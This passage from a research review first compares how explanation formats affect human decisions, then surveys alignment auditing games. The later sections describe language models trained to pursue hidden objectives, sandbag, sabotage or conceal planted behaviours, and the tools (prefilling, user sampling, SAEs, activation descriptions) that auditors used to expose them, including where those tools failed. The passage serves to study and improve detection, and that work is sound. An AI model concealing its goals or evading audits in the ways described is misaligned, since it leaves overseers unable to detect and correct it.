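A counterfactual search can find a cause only if a person or program changes it. Suppose the hiring model rejects applicants from one postcode, but only when the application arrives on a Sunday. An auditor could edit the wording of thousands of CVs without discovering this, because the arrival date is not part of the CV. If no application in the test arrived on a Sunday, the auditor would not even see the behaviour that needs explaining.

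Overdetermination can mislead researchers who edit inputs, just as it can mislead those who disable parts of a network. If either "women's chess club" or the name of a women's college is enough for a rejection, a CV that contains both will still be rejected when only one is deleted. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. If 20 details can each be kept or removed, there are more than a million versions of the CV, and collecting 30 responses to each would take more than 31 million runs.

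Rare behaviour is also hard to find. If a model does something harmful in one of every 1,000 responses to a prompt, a batch of 30 responses has a 97% chance of containing no example. Even if an example did appear, CHIVE would discard the behaviour, because it investigates only behaviours that occur in at least 30% of responses.

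## Human studies that compare several formats

Most of the experiments described so far tested one format at a time, on different tasks and with different AI systems, so they cannot show whether a rationale works better than a heat map. Few researchers have run a fair comparison, which gives several formats to similar people doing the same task. Many never test their explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that only 128 of the 18,254 papers searched (0.7%) included any evaluation with people. The keyword search probably missed some, but the true share would be small even if it had missed most of them.

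### The average effect of an explanation

The strongest evidence comes from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of classification tasks. To put them on one scale, Haag used the standardised mean difference (SMD), with a correction for small samples:

SMD = (average score with explanations − average score in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of individual scores

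People who saw an AI's predictions with explanations did better than people who had no help, with a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). They did only slightly better than people who saw the predictions alone (SMD 0.09, 0.01 to 0.16), so most of the benefit evidently came from the predictions. If the standard deviation of individual accuracy is 15 percentage points, these are gains of about 8 points and 1.4 points.

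Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, rating it higher if, for instance, the researchers had not explained how they assigned people to groups. The average advantage of explanations over predictions alone was 0.05 in low-risk studies and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

Haag also calculated the advantage separately for three types of explanation:

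| Explanation added to the AI's prediction | SMD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions, including saliency maps | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only feature attributions had a significant effect, but the differences between the formats were not significant. The wide intervals for examples and counterfactuals are consistent with moderate benefit or harm. The averages also come from partly different sets of experiments, so a format may look better because researchers tested it on easier tasks.

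Effects this small help explain why single experiments disagree. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an SMD of 0.09. Most have a few dozen, so they usually find no significant difference, and the significant differences they do find tend to be overestimates.

The meta-analysis excluded studies in which people predicted a model's output, so it does not cover simulatability. It also had no category for rationales written by language models.

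### Text and heat maps for doctors

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat et al., 2024) compared written explanations with saliency maps. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The AI was right in 70% of cases. Each participant judged 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a saliency map (Grad-CAM), 20 with a short written explanation and 20 with both.

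A model trained on real radiology reports wrote the text. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, which is different from whether it was faithful to the AI. For example, an explanation could correctly describe a shadow on the lung and still accompany the wrong diagnosis.

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. But participants were more accurate with text alone than with the other two explanations in some kinds of case, and less accurate in others. The table shows the size of these differences.

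| Case | Compared with a map alone | Compared with text and a map |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | −6.2 points | −7.3 points |
| AI right, but explanation among the less correct half | +6.6 points | +5.7 points |

Both rows fit a general tendency to agree with the AI more when its explanation was in words. Participants agreed with it 67.3% of the time with text alone and 63.8% on average with the other explanation types. When the AI was wrong but its text explanation was in the more correct half, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than without an explanation.

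The participants preferred text, even though it made them worst at catching the AI's mistakes. On average they ranked it 1.85 out of four, ahead of text with a map (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and a map alone (3.11). They also estimated that the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the same classifier made all the suggestions. A hospital that chose a format by asking its doctors would therefore probably choose text.

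### Preference and performance

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also found that ratings were a poor guide to performance. They asked 286 crowd workers 14 common-sense questions about imaginary people. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on five of them. One group saw only the suggestions, while seven others also saw one of these explanations:

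| Explanation | Average rating, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 177 |
| Similar past cases | 172 |
| Sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 |
| Relevance score for each feature | 167 |
| Share of experts choosing each answer | 166 |
| Decision tree | 164 |
| None | 158 |
| Table of probabilities | 145 |

The ratings are sums of answers to 30 questions about how understandable and usable the explanations were. Participants rated counterfactuals significantly higher than no explanation, and the table of probabilities significantly lower than every other explanation. But the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, in how often they followed the agent or in how long they took. With about 36 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation or more, so it may have missed smaller effects on accuracy.

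The high rating for counterfactuals did not carry over to another task. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people decided on eight loan applications. Some participants had no AI, some saw only its prediction, and others saw the prediction with examples, feature scores, rules or a counterfactual. Participants found counterfactuals less understandable, but counterfactuals improved overall accuracy and feature scores did not. When the AI was right, counterfactuals also made people rely on it more and reduced their mental effort. The accuracy gain may therefore have come partly from people agreeing more often with correct predictions.

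The two experiments used very different counterfactuals. Silva and colleagues wrote theirs by hand as sentences about everyday situations and refined them in pilot studies. A counterfactual for a loan application changes financial details that many people rarely think about.

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), people who liked the explanations more did worse. The 136 participants read short texts and judged whether an AI had correctly answered eight questions about the texts. Four of the answers were wrong. Some groups saw words highlighted by software, or by people who had marked the words that supported an answer. Others saw explanations written by people or ChatGPT, or a sentence taken from the text. Participants believed all the explanations came from the AI.

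The highlights and the written explanations went with different questions, so the two halves of this table are not comparable with each other.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| **Questions with highlights** | |
| No highlights | 79.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.8% |
| Conservative LRP, another attribution method | 72.5% |
| Words marked by people | 71.9% |
| Only the answer highlighted | 71.7% |
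| **Questions with written explanations** | |
| No explanation | 72.5% |
| Written by people | 76.7% |
| Written by ChatGPT | 67.5% |
| Sentence from the text | 67.5% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly on either set of questions, though each group had only 15 or 16 people. Participants rated the words marked by people 1.2 points more helpful than integrated gradients on a five-point scale. Integrated gradients scored lowest for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, and took longer to use, but the people who saw them made the most correct judgements.

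Participants who were more accurate tended to trust the AI less (correlation −0.38), find the explanations less helpful (−0.26) and be less satisfied (−0.25). This does not prove that helpful explanations cause mistakes, because people rated each explanation after judging the answer, and someone who had missed an error would have found the explanation helpful. Distrust was also unusually useful in this study because half the AI's answers were wrong.

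Silva and colleagues found a weak correlation in the opposite direction (0.15) between ratings and accuracy. Their agent was right more often, and participants saw the correct answer and their running score after each question, so anyone misled by an explanation knew it before rating it. Pafla and colleagues gave no such feedback, and people making most real decisions do not get it at the time either. Satisfaction surveys are probably least reliable without this feedback, because people do not know which explanations misled them.

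### Conclusions that an explanation does not support

An explanation can be accurate and easy to read, and still lead people to believe something it never showed. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each participant saw four explanations of simple models that predicted the risk of a disease:

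- a chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a decision surface, which plots two features against each other and colours the areas of high and low predicted risk
- a counterfactual
- the model's complete structure, as either a formula or a decision tree

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained the information needed to judge only one of them.

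When the explanation contained the answer, 85% of participants were right with the decision surface, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model's structure. When it did not, they did much worse with every format. They did best with counterfactuals, but only 39% recognised that they could not infer the answer, and guessing would have been right 33% of the time. Participants found the decision surface and the importance chart easiest to understand, and were significantly more likely to over-interpret them than counterfactuals.

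According to one statement about the importance chart, increasing a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The chart showed how much the model relied on each feature, but not whether a higher value raised or lowered the predicted risk. Participants who wrongly drew conclusions from the chart were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

Each format needed its own statements, so some of the differences between formats may reflect how tempting particular statements were. People are still likely to read too much into explanations of other decisions. A recruiter might see a chart that ranks leadership experience as the hiring model's most important feature and conclude that a particular candidate was rejected for lacking it. The chart describes the model's decisions in general, so it could be accurate even if the word "women's" was the reason for this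 rejection. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits alongside it, but they did not test whether people would take notice.

### When examples reveal the answer but not the mistake

Being able to predict an AI's answer doesn't always help people decide whether to accept it. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell measured both abilities in the same people. Their 274 participants, who were crowd workers, students and others recruited at a university, identified birds in 12 photographs using reference pictures. They gave an answer, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 7 of the 12 photographs, about as often as the participants were on their own.

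One group saw only the AI's suggestion. A second also saw a SHAP map of influential pixels, and a third saw the two training photographs that the AI's network represented most similarly. The last group saw those two photographs with SHAP maps overlaid.

| Shown with the suggestion | Final accuracy | Wrong first answers corrected after right advice | Right first answers kept despite wrong advice |
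|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| SHAP map | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Examples | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Examples with SHAP maps | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

None of the explanations improved final accuracy over the AI's suggestion alone. Participants made significantly more corrections with examples than with SHAP maps, but they kept significantly fewer right answers with examples than with no explanation. This suggests that examples made the AI's advice more persuasive whether it was right or wrong.

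In a second task, participants saw four new photographs with explanations but no suggestions, and predicted what the AI would say. When the AI was wrong and both examples showed the species it had chosen, people with examples predicted its answer correctly 33.6 percentage points more often than people with SHAP maps. This is unsurprising because two photographs of the chosen species almost reveal the answer. But if that species looks like the bird in the original photograph, the examples also make the wrong answer seem correct. Each combination of AI correctness and explanation quality used only one photograph, so the size of the difference may depend heavily on which birds were shown.

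Examples have worked better in some other experiments. In the earlier tests by Nguyen and colleagues, examples helped people judge labels for everyday objects but not for dog breeds. Casolin and colleagues cite an image classification study by Humer and colleagues, in which examples helped people identify wrong advice and feature maps had no significant effect. The results may differ because examples expose a mistake only when they look noticeably different from the input. Someone shown a photograph of a lorry would quickly see that a picture of a bus had been wrongly labelled "lorry", but a photograph of a similar sparrow might reassure someone whose picture had been labelled as the wrong species.

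Kayser and colleagues cite work by Hase and colleagues (2020) in which users' preferences also did not match how well they could predict a model's behaviour. Silva and colleagues cite a related experiment in which Hase and Bansal (2020) found that feature importance improved computer science students' understanding of a model's decisions.

### Does combining formats help?

Showing two formats together might be safer than showing one if each has different weaknesses. The chest X-ray experiment provides the best evidence for this. When the AI was wrong, adding a map to the text removed the loss of accuracy that text alone had caused. The map added almost no time. Participants spent an average of 43.1 seconds on each X-ray with both formats and 42.8 seconds with text alone, compared with 36.0 seconds with no explanation.

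The combination did best when right advice came with one of the more correct explanations, or wrong advice with one of the less correct ones. In these cases, participants were 6.3 points more accurate with both formats than with no explanation, 4.5 points more accurate than with a map alone, and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone.

A doctor cannot use this result to decide when to look at both explanations, because that would require knowing whether the AI is right. Over all cases, the combination was not significantly better than no explanation. A developer could use the result before release by having experts rate explanations for cases with known diagnoses and checking how often correct explanations accompany correct advice. Kayser and colleagues chose cases to cover the full range of explanation quality, so doctors might benefit more from the combination than they did in this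 study if they used a system whose explanations are usually wrong when its advice is wrong.

Combining formats had no advantage in the bird experiment. People who saw examples with SHAP maps had the lowest final accuracy and kept right answers least often, although they did not differ significantly from people who saw examples alone. Casolin and colleagues designed the maps and examples to convey roughly the same information, and suggest that showing it twice may have overloaded people. They also cite an experiment by Robbemond and colleagues in which combining different kinds of presentation improved decisions.

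These results, together with Mishra and colleagues' finding that richer displays reduced the share of AI errors people caught, do not support adding formats by default. A second format seems most likely to help if it lets the reader check the first. For example, if the text describes a problem in the right lung but a map highlights the left one, the doctor has a reason to doubt the AI. Adding a SHAP map to a misleading example does not give the reader that kind of warning.

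### Why the results conflict

The four experiments below differ in the formats they tested, who took part, how often the AI was right and where the explanations came from.

| Experiment | Participants | AI advice that was right | Source of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayser and colleagues | Doctors and medical students | 70% | Software |
| Silva and colleagues | Crowd workers | 64% | Researchers |
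| Casolin and colleagues | Crowd workers, students and others | 58% | Software |
| Pafla and colleagues | Online participants | 50% | Software and other people |

Whether it helps to persuade people to follow an AI's advice depends largely on how accurate the advice is. The hotel review experiment suggested that even a random heat map can raise accuracy if the AI is much better than its users, but the same persuasion will lower accuracy when the AI is worse than they are. When results are averaged over all cases, a format can therefore look useful in one experiment and harmful in another, even though people respond to it the same way in both.

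Experiments also differ in what the comparison group sees. Some show only the AI's prediction, while others add its confidence, and Haag had to treat both as the same baseline. The difference could matter a great deal, because an explanation adds less if people already know which predictions are doubtful. In two further experiments, on loans and job screening, Cau and Spano found that the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor of accuracy and over-reliance in their analysis.

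Studies also differ in whether they give participants feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) identified ten studies that told participants how they were performing during the main task, and only some of these included explanations. People who learn which answers were wrong can gradually work out when to ignore an explanation, but without feedback they may repeat the same mistake throughout.

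Researchers also measure different things. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey by Rong and colleagues, who attributed inconsistent findings on trust, understanding and performance mainly to differences in how studies measured them. As the bird experiment shows, a format that helps people predict an AI's answer may not help them judge whether the answer is right, so the same format could count as a success in one study and a failure in another.

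Even when studies use the same measure, a format can succeed only if it tells people something useful that they do not already know. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis found that formats often failed to do this. Haag adds that the information must also suit the task. For instance, a counterfactual could help someone explore how a model behaves but slow down someone who only needs to sort images quickly. This could explain why the type of explanation alone did not predict the results, although the meta-analysis did not measure how well each explanation suited its task.

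Crowd workers are a doubtful substitute for experts, but expertise affects some formats differently from others. Kayser and colleagues cite a study in which visual explanations improved diagnoses by doctors who were not specialists in the task. According to Casolin and colleagues, Morrison and colleagues found that experts in bird identification were more easily misled by correct examples that accompanied wrong advice. An expert can see that the examples do show the species the AI named, and may take this as a sign that the AI is competent. In the bird experiment, the formats produced different results only among participants who started out at least as accurate as the AI, so a test on beginners could miss a problem that affects skilled users most.

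### Ordinary errors and concealed misbehaviour

The AI systems in these experiments made ordinary mistakes, such as confusing two birds or diagnosing pneumonia in a healthy lung. None was deceptive, and the explanations sometimes revealed the mistakes. In the chest X-ray experiment, people did better with maps when wrong advice came with a visibly poor explanation. A model that concealed its reasons might produce a flawless explanation for a harmful decision, so practice at spotting poor explanations would not help.

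An auditor's job also differs from the tasks in these experiments. Participants judged one output at a time and could usually check it against a photograph or a short text. They spent less than a minute on each X-ray. Auditors may have days, but they need to notice patterns across thousands of outputs that each look acceptable. In the chess club example, every rejected CV might have a real weakness, so the bias would show up only when someone compared many applications.

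None of these experiments recruited regulators or professional auditors of AI. The doctors were the closest to professional overseers, but they checked diagnoses rather than investigating the AI. The experiments also did not test circuit diagrams or activation descriptions, the two formats developers are most likely to use when they suspect a model of deception.

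## Tests in which auditors must find planted misbehaviour

In an auditing game, a red team of researchers trains a model to misbehave in a particular way. Auditors who don't know what the red team did then investigate the model and report what they think is wrong with it. The red team knows the answer, so researchers can check every report for accuracy and compare how well auditors do with different tools.

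### Recognising triggers in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults in an image classifier, each linking a trigger to a wrong label. Four triggers were small stickers, four were visual styles such as wood grain, and four were everyday objects. The classifier labelled 95.8% of photographs containing a smiley sticker as bullfrogs, and 30.8% of those containing a fork as cicadas. A test on ordinary photographs would not reveal the smiley trigger, because none would contain the sticker.

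A saliency map can expose a trigger only if the auditor already has an image that contains it. Casper and colleagues tested 16 saliency methods on images in which the trigger was a sticker, and most did little or no better than an edge detector at locating the sticker.

They then tested nine methods that create or assemble images to show what pushes the classifier towards a given label. For each fault, participants looked at the images and chose the trigger from eight options. A hundred people saw each method's images, and another hundred saw the images from all nine.

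The best methods did better than the 12.5% expected from guessing, but none helped people identify the triggers more than half the time, and none worked for visual styles. People who saw images from all nine methods did best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

A real audit would be harder in at least two ways. The software did not have to identify which wrong label to investigate, and participants only had to recognise the trigger in a list. Casper and colleagues add that planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong association, which may make it easier to find than a natural fault.

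One of the nine methods came close to changing only the format of another's results. People often find artificial images hard to describe, so this method took the artificial patches that the other would produce and looked for natural photographs that the classifier represented similarly. Both methods were among the best of the nine. However, the software kept only the photographs that best fooled the classifier, so the content changed too.

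### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which auditors had to discover the hidden motive behind a language model's odd habits. The motive was to do whatever the model believed would score highly with reward models, which grade another model's responses during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, its training began with documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases all reward models supposedly shared, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

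According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams that received the model's weights and samples of its training data all found the hidden objective. A fourth team could only send the model messages through an API, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

VentureBeat describes two techniques that exposed the objective. In one, researchers made the model write the user's next message. The model had been trained to conceal the objective only when speaking as the assistant, so its imitation of the user sometimes revealed it in full. In the other, they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features that became active when the model was processing its objective, even during innocuous conversations.

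The result is good evidence that access matters, although only one team was limited to the API, so a difference in skill could also have contributed. It doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because every winning team had both. Anthropic later said that the successful interpretability tools in this game worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data.

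Human auditors have also failed such tests. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the UK AI Security Institute's red team trained models to sandbag, or deliberately perform worse than they could. Ten detection methods, including some that used the models' activations, did not reliably identify these models.

### From human teams to AI agents

Auditing games with human auditors are hard to repeat. As Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out, auditors cannot replay a game once they know the answer, they vary in skill, and there are too few experts for statistically meaningful results. AI agents can repeat the same investigation many times with no memory of earlier attempts.

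In 2025, Anthropic's investigator agent found the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' game in 13% of runs. It tended to stick to its first ideas. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used the game while developing the agent, so its success rates may be lower on unfamiliar models.

Most auditing games contain only faulty models, so they don't measure false alarms. An exception is a blind test in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). One person, working with an auditing agent, identified all three models that the red team had trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared the two harmless ones. Random guessing would classify all five correctly one time in 32. The saboteurs were relatively easy to catch, though, because the red team had not trained them to hide what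 they were doing.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of auditing tools. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

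The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 documents that described it, written as reports on fictional evaluations.

Many of these models confessed when asked about their behaviour, so the researchers also trained them to keep it secret. The milder version trained them only on replies that revealed nothing, and the stronger version also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of secrecy training gave 56 models.

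The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. It could always talk to the target model and set that model's instructions. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues tested the auditor with conversation alone and with each of 12 additional tools. They ran each of the 13 configurations 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

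Four of the tools only changed how the agent obtained outputs from the target:

- Prefilling let the agent write the first words of the target's reply.
- User sampling made the target write a user's message, as in Marks and colleagues' game.
- Text completion made the target continue a piece of raw text, with no conversation around it.
- Petri, an automated testing program, supplied summaries and transcripts of conversations it had already held with the target.

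Three more tools automated the first three. For these, another model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the agent received all the prompts and outputs together.

The remaining five were white-box tools, which used the target's activations. One listed active SAE features, and another supplied an activation oracle's descriptions. A third, the logit lens, showed which words the model would favour if it had to choose one from an intermediate activation. The other two were steering tools, which added a direction to the activations, either towards honesty or towards the kind of reply that prefilling produced, and showed the agent the altered reply next to the normal one.

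These are the overall results for nine of the 13 configurations, three of which share a row:

| Tool added to conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion without automation | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

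The three best tools gave the agent a large, varied sample of what the target would write but no explanation, so the agent had to find the pattern itself.

The effect of white-box tools depended on the target's training. The second table shows the average change in success rate across all five white-box tools, compared with conversation alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Milder secrecy training | Stronger secrecy training |
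|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Less than 1 point | −3.8 points |

The best tool, automated text completion, was also inconsistent. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents, which implies an average of about 31% on the other two groups. The tool suited the way the researchers had planted the behaviour, since a model that learned its behaviour from documents may reproduce similar documents when it continues raw text. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger secrecy training, no tool beat conversation alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

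### Why agents missed evidence they already had

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested most of the tools without an investigating agent. In one test, they gave a tool's outputs to Claude Haiku 4.5 and asked it to guess the behaviour. In another, they told a stronger model what the behaviour was and asked whether each output was good evidence of it. Some tools that did well in these tests did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

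Agents sometimes used tools poorly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without automation, the agent never used it. When agents had prefilling, they often made the target begin with words it would probably have written anyway. The automated versions helped largely because they did this work for the agent.

Tools could also distract agents from better strategies. Agents that read Petri's summaries tested the target themselves only about a third as often as agents without them, and half of these agents spent their tests on ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. They identified the model that withheld information to protect animals in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 for agents that could only hold conversations. But they identified a model that agreed with users' mistakes more often, in 41 of 64 runs compared with 17. Steering towards honesty also distracted agents,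 because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which the agents then investigated.

The third difficulty was turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The SAE tool listed a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". Its relevance is obvious to someone who knows the answer, but the agents asked the target general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but agents reported flattery.

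These causes have different remedies. A better layout might help an agent notice the feature about programming problems, but it would not help an agent that never opened the list. An agent that reads the list but cannot think of what to test may need suggested experiments more than a clearer description.

### Improving a tool without changing its format

Later work on the same benchmark suggests that a tool's design can matter more than its format. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) rebuilt the honesty-steering tool with new training examples and a different way of adjusting activations. On the models trained on documents, agents succeeded in about 42% to 44% of runs without steering, 35% to 39% with the original tool, and 83% to 91% with the rebuilt tool.

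In both versions, the agent read replies that the target wrote while its activations were steered, so the format was essentially the same. Anyone judging the format by the first version would have rejected it. The published comparison covers only models trained on documents, which were the easier targets for many tools.

Shenoy and colleagues improved another familiar format, the model's own description of itself. They trained hundreds of copies of a model to have different known behaviours, then trained one small add-on, an introspection adapter, that made each copy describe its behaviour when asked. The adapter also made many new models describe behaviours that were not in the adapter's training data.

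With this tool, agents identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of AuditBench runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. The lead may be smaller than it looks, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool. Because the researchers had planted the behaviours, they could train the adapter by rewarding true accounts of them, which is rarely possible in a model's ordinary training.

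The adapter did less well at explaining why a model misbehaved. Shenoy and colleagues attached it to a Llama-based copy of the model from Marks and colleagues' game. The copy's responses described 16 of its 52 biases, compared with two without the adapter, but never mentioned trying to please reward models. The adapter also produced false alarms. AuditBench models that did not sandbag described sandbagging in 15.8% of their responses, compared with 33.0% for models that secretly sandbagged.

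An auditor may not need an explanation to test a suspicion. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly trained models on examples that openly show a suspected behaviour, allowing only a small part of each model to change. Models that already had the behaviour tended to learn it faster than models that did not. The auditor gets a learning curve but no explanation of the cause.

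This method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they came from, even when the training examples were only related to the hidden behaviour. It also worked on a fault that nobody had planted, a Qwen model's tendency to claim it had run code when it had not. However, the auditor must already suspect roughly the right behaviour, and Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

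### Finding a motive from activation descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in text, could reveal the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' game. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original study. Depending on the condition, it could talk to the target, read SAE features, read NLA descriptions or search the target's training data. To win, the auditor had to do more than list the target's habits; it had to establish in its report that the target knew these habits exploited recognised biases of reward models.

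Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and then read descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

The SAE did not reliably help. It found features for particular habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA helped agents identify the motive but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

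The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA read activations from a layer just before the middle of the target model. Descriptions from NLAs that read a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never mentioned reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to choose, and might wrongly take those descriptions as evidence that the model had no such motive.

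Searching the right training data was more effective than reading activations. Agents that could search only the first-stage training data, which contained the fictional study, often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost immediately. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they expected to find the cause there and spent most of their time on it. The NLA helped these agents but not the first group.

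### Access, content and format

The NLA and SAE differed in content as well as format, so this comparison does not show that prose is a better format than a feature list. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both on general text that did not include the fictional study. However, the NLA started as a copy of the misaligned target, so it may have contained information about the study from the beginning, which the SAE lacked. Earlier agents had won the game with an SAE trained on the documents and failed with one that was not, although both SAEs produced the same kind of list. If a language model had rewritten the unsuccessful SAE's output as prose, the prose would still have mentioned chocolate and left out reward models.

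AuditBench includes a more direct comparison for a model that opposed AI regulation. On the version trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training, agents found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with conversation alone, eight with the SAE's feature list and 14 with the activation oracle's text. The difference between the two tools might reflect an advantage of prose, but they read different layers, and the oracle gave five answers for every token. With so few runs, the difference also falls just short of statistical significance. Agents found the behaviour in 15 runs with automated prefilling and in 15 with automated text completion.

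AuditBench also filtered the white-box outputs, which were too long and noisy for agents to use in raw form. It kept only the 50 strongest SAE features at each token, discarded features that concerned only grammar or punctuation, and then removed tokens whose remaining features had no common theme. A disappointing result for feature lists may therefore reflect this filtering as well as the list format. AuditBench did not test saliency maps, circuit diagrams or CHIVE-style lists of edits.

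Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal representations. Misbehaviour that develops gradually over ordinary training could be spread more widely. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones, and the tools did not help in their own tests on natural behaviours.

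Planting a behaviour can also make a tool look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* examined 19 models with harmless planted quirks and found that the logit lens tended to reveal the quirk better in models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. In a separate set of models, the original training had damaged conversational ability, and retraining by another method largely restored it. A tool's score in an auditing game therefore depends partly on how carefully the red team trained the target.

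AI auditors are also imperfect substitutes for people. An agent can read thousands of short descriptions in one session, so it may cope with a format that would exhaust a person. But Anthropic found that its agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways that a person would not. A circuit diagram might work better for people, who can follow arrows on a page, and a list of the same connections might work better for an agent, but neither the human games nor the agent games have tested this.

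AuditBench counts a run as a success even if nine of its ten guesses are false, and every model in the benchmark has planted misbehaviour to find. An employer who received such a report on the hiring model would have to investigate all ten suspicions, and all ten could be wrong if the model was harmless.

### An experiment on format alone

To test whether format matters, researchers would need to give similar auditors the same finding about the same model in different formats. No auditing game described here did this. The experiment described earlier, in which 240 people received the same causal facts as either plain text or a story, had the right design, but its participants were not asked to find misbehaviour.

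For the hiring model, the finding might be that a feature for female-associated activities activated on the word "women's" and contributed a stated amount to the rejection. Four groups of auditors could each receive this finding in a different format: a ranked list of features, a small circuit diagram, two sentences, or a CV with the word highlighted and labelled. Before the experiment, independent readers should check that every version contains the same facts. Each group would then have the same amount of time, or number of tokens, to investigate.

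Two more groups would act as controls. One would receive no finding, and the other would receive a finding from an unrelated model, which would serve the same purpose as Lai and Tan's random heat map.

Some of the target models should have no planted behaviour, so that the experiment measures false alarms as well as correct detections. Some findings should contain errors, because a format that helps auditors understand a true finding may also make a false one more convincing. The doctors who checked X-rays agreed with the AI more often when its explanation was in words, and auditors might do the same.

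Researchers would need about 390 independent audits per format to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in successful audits from 45% to 55%. AI agents could easily complete that many, but repeated runs on the same model are not fully independent, so the experiment would also need many different models. Human experts could not carry out hundreds of investigations that each last several days, but they could do shorter tasks, such as spending an hour deciding whether one suspicion about a model is correct. These tasks would show which format makes a finding easiest to check, but not which one best helps an auditor think of the right suspicion.

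## How developers and auditors investigate models in practice

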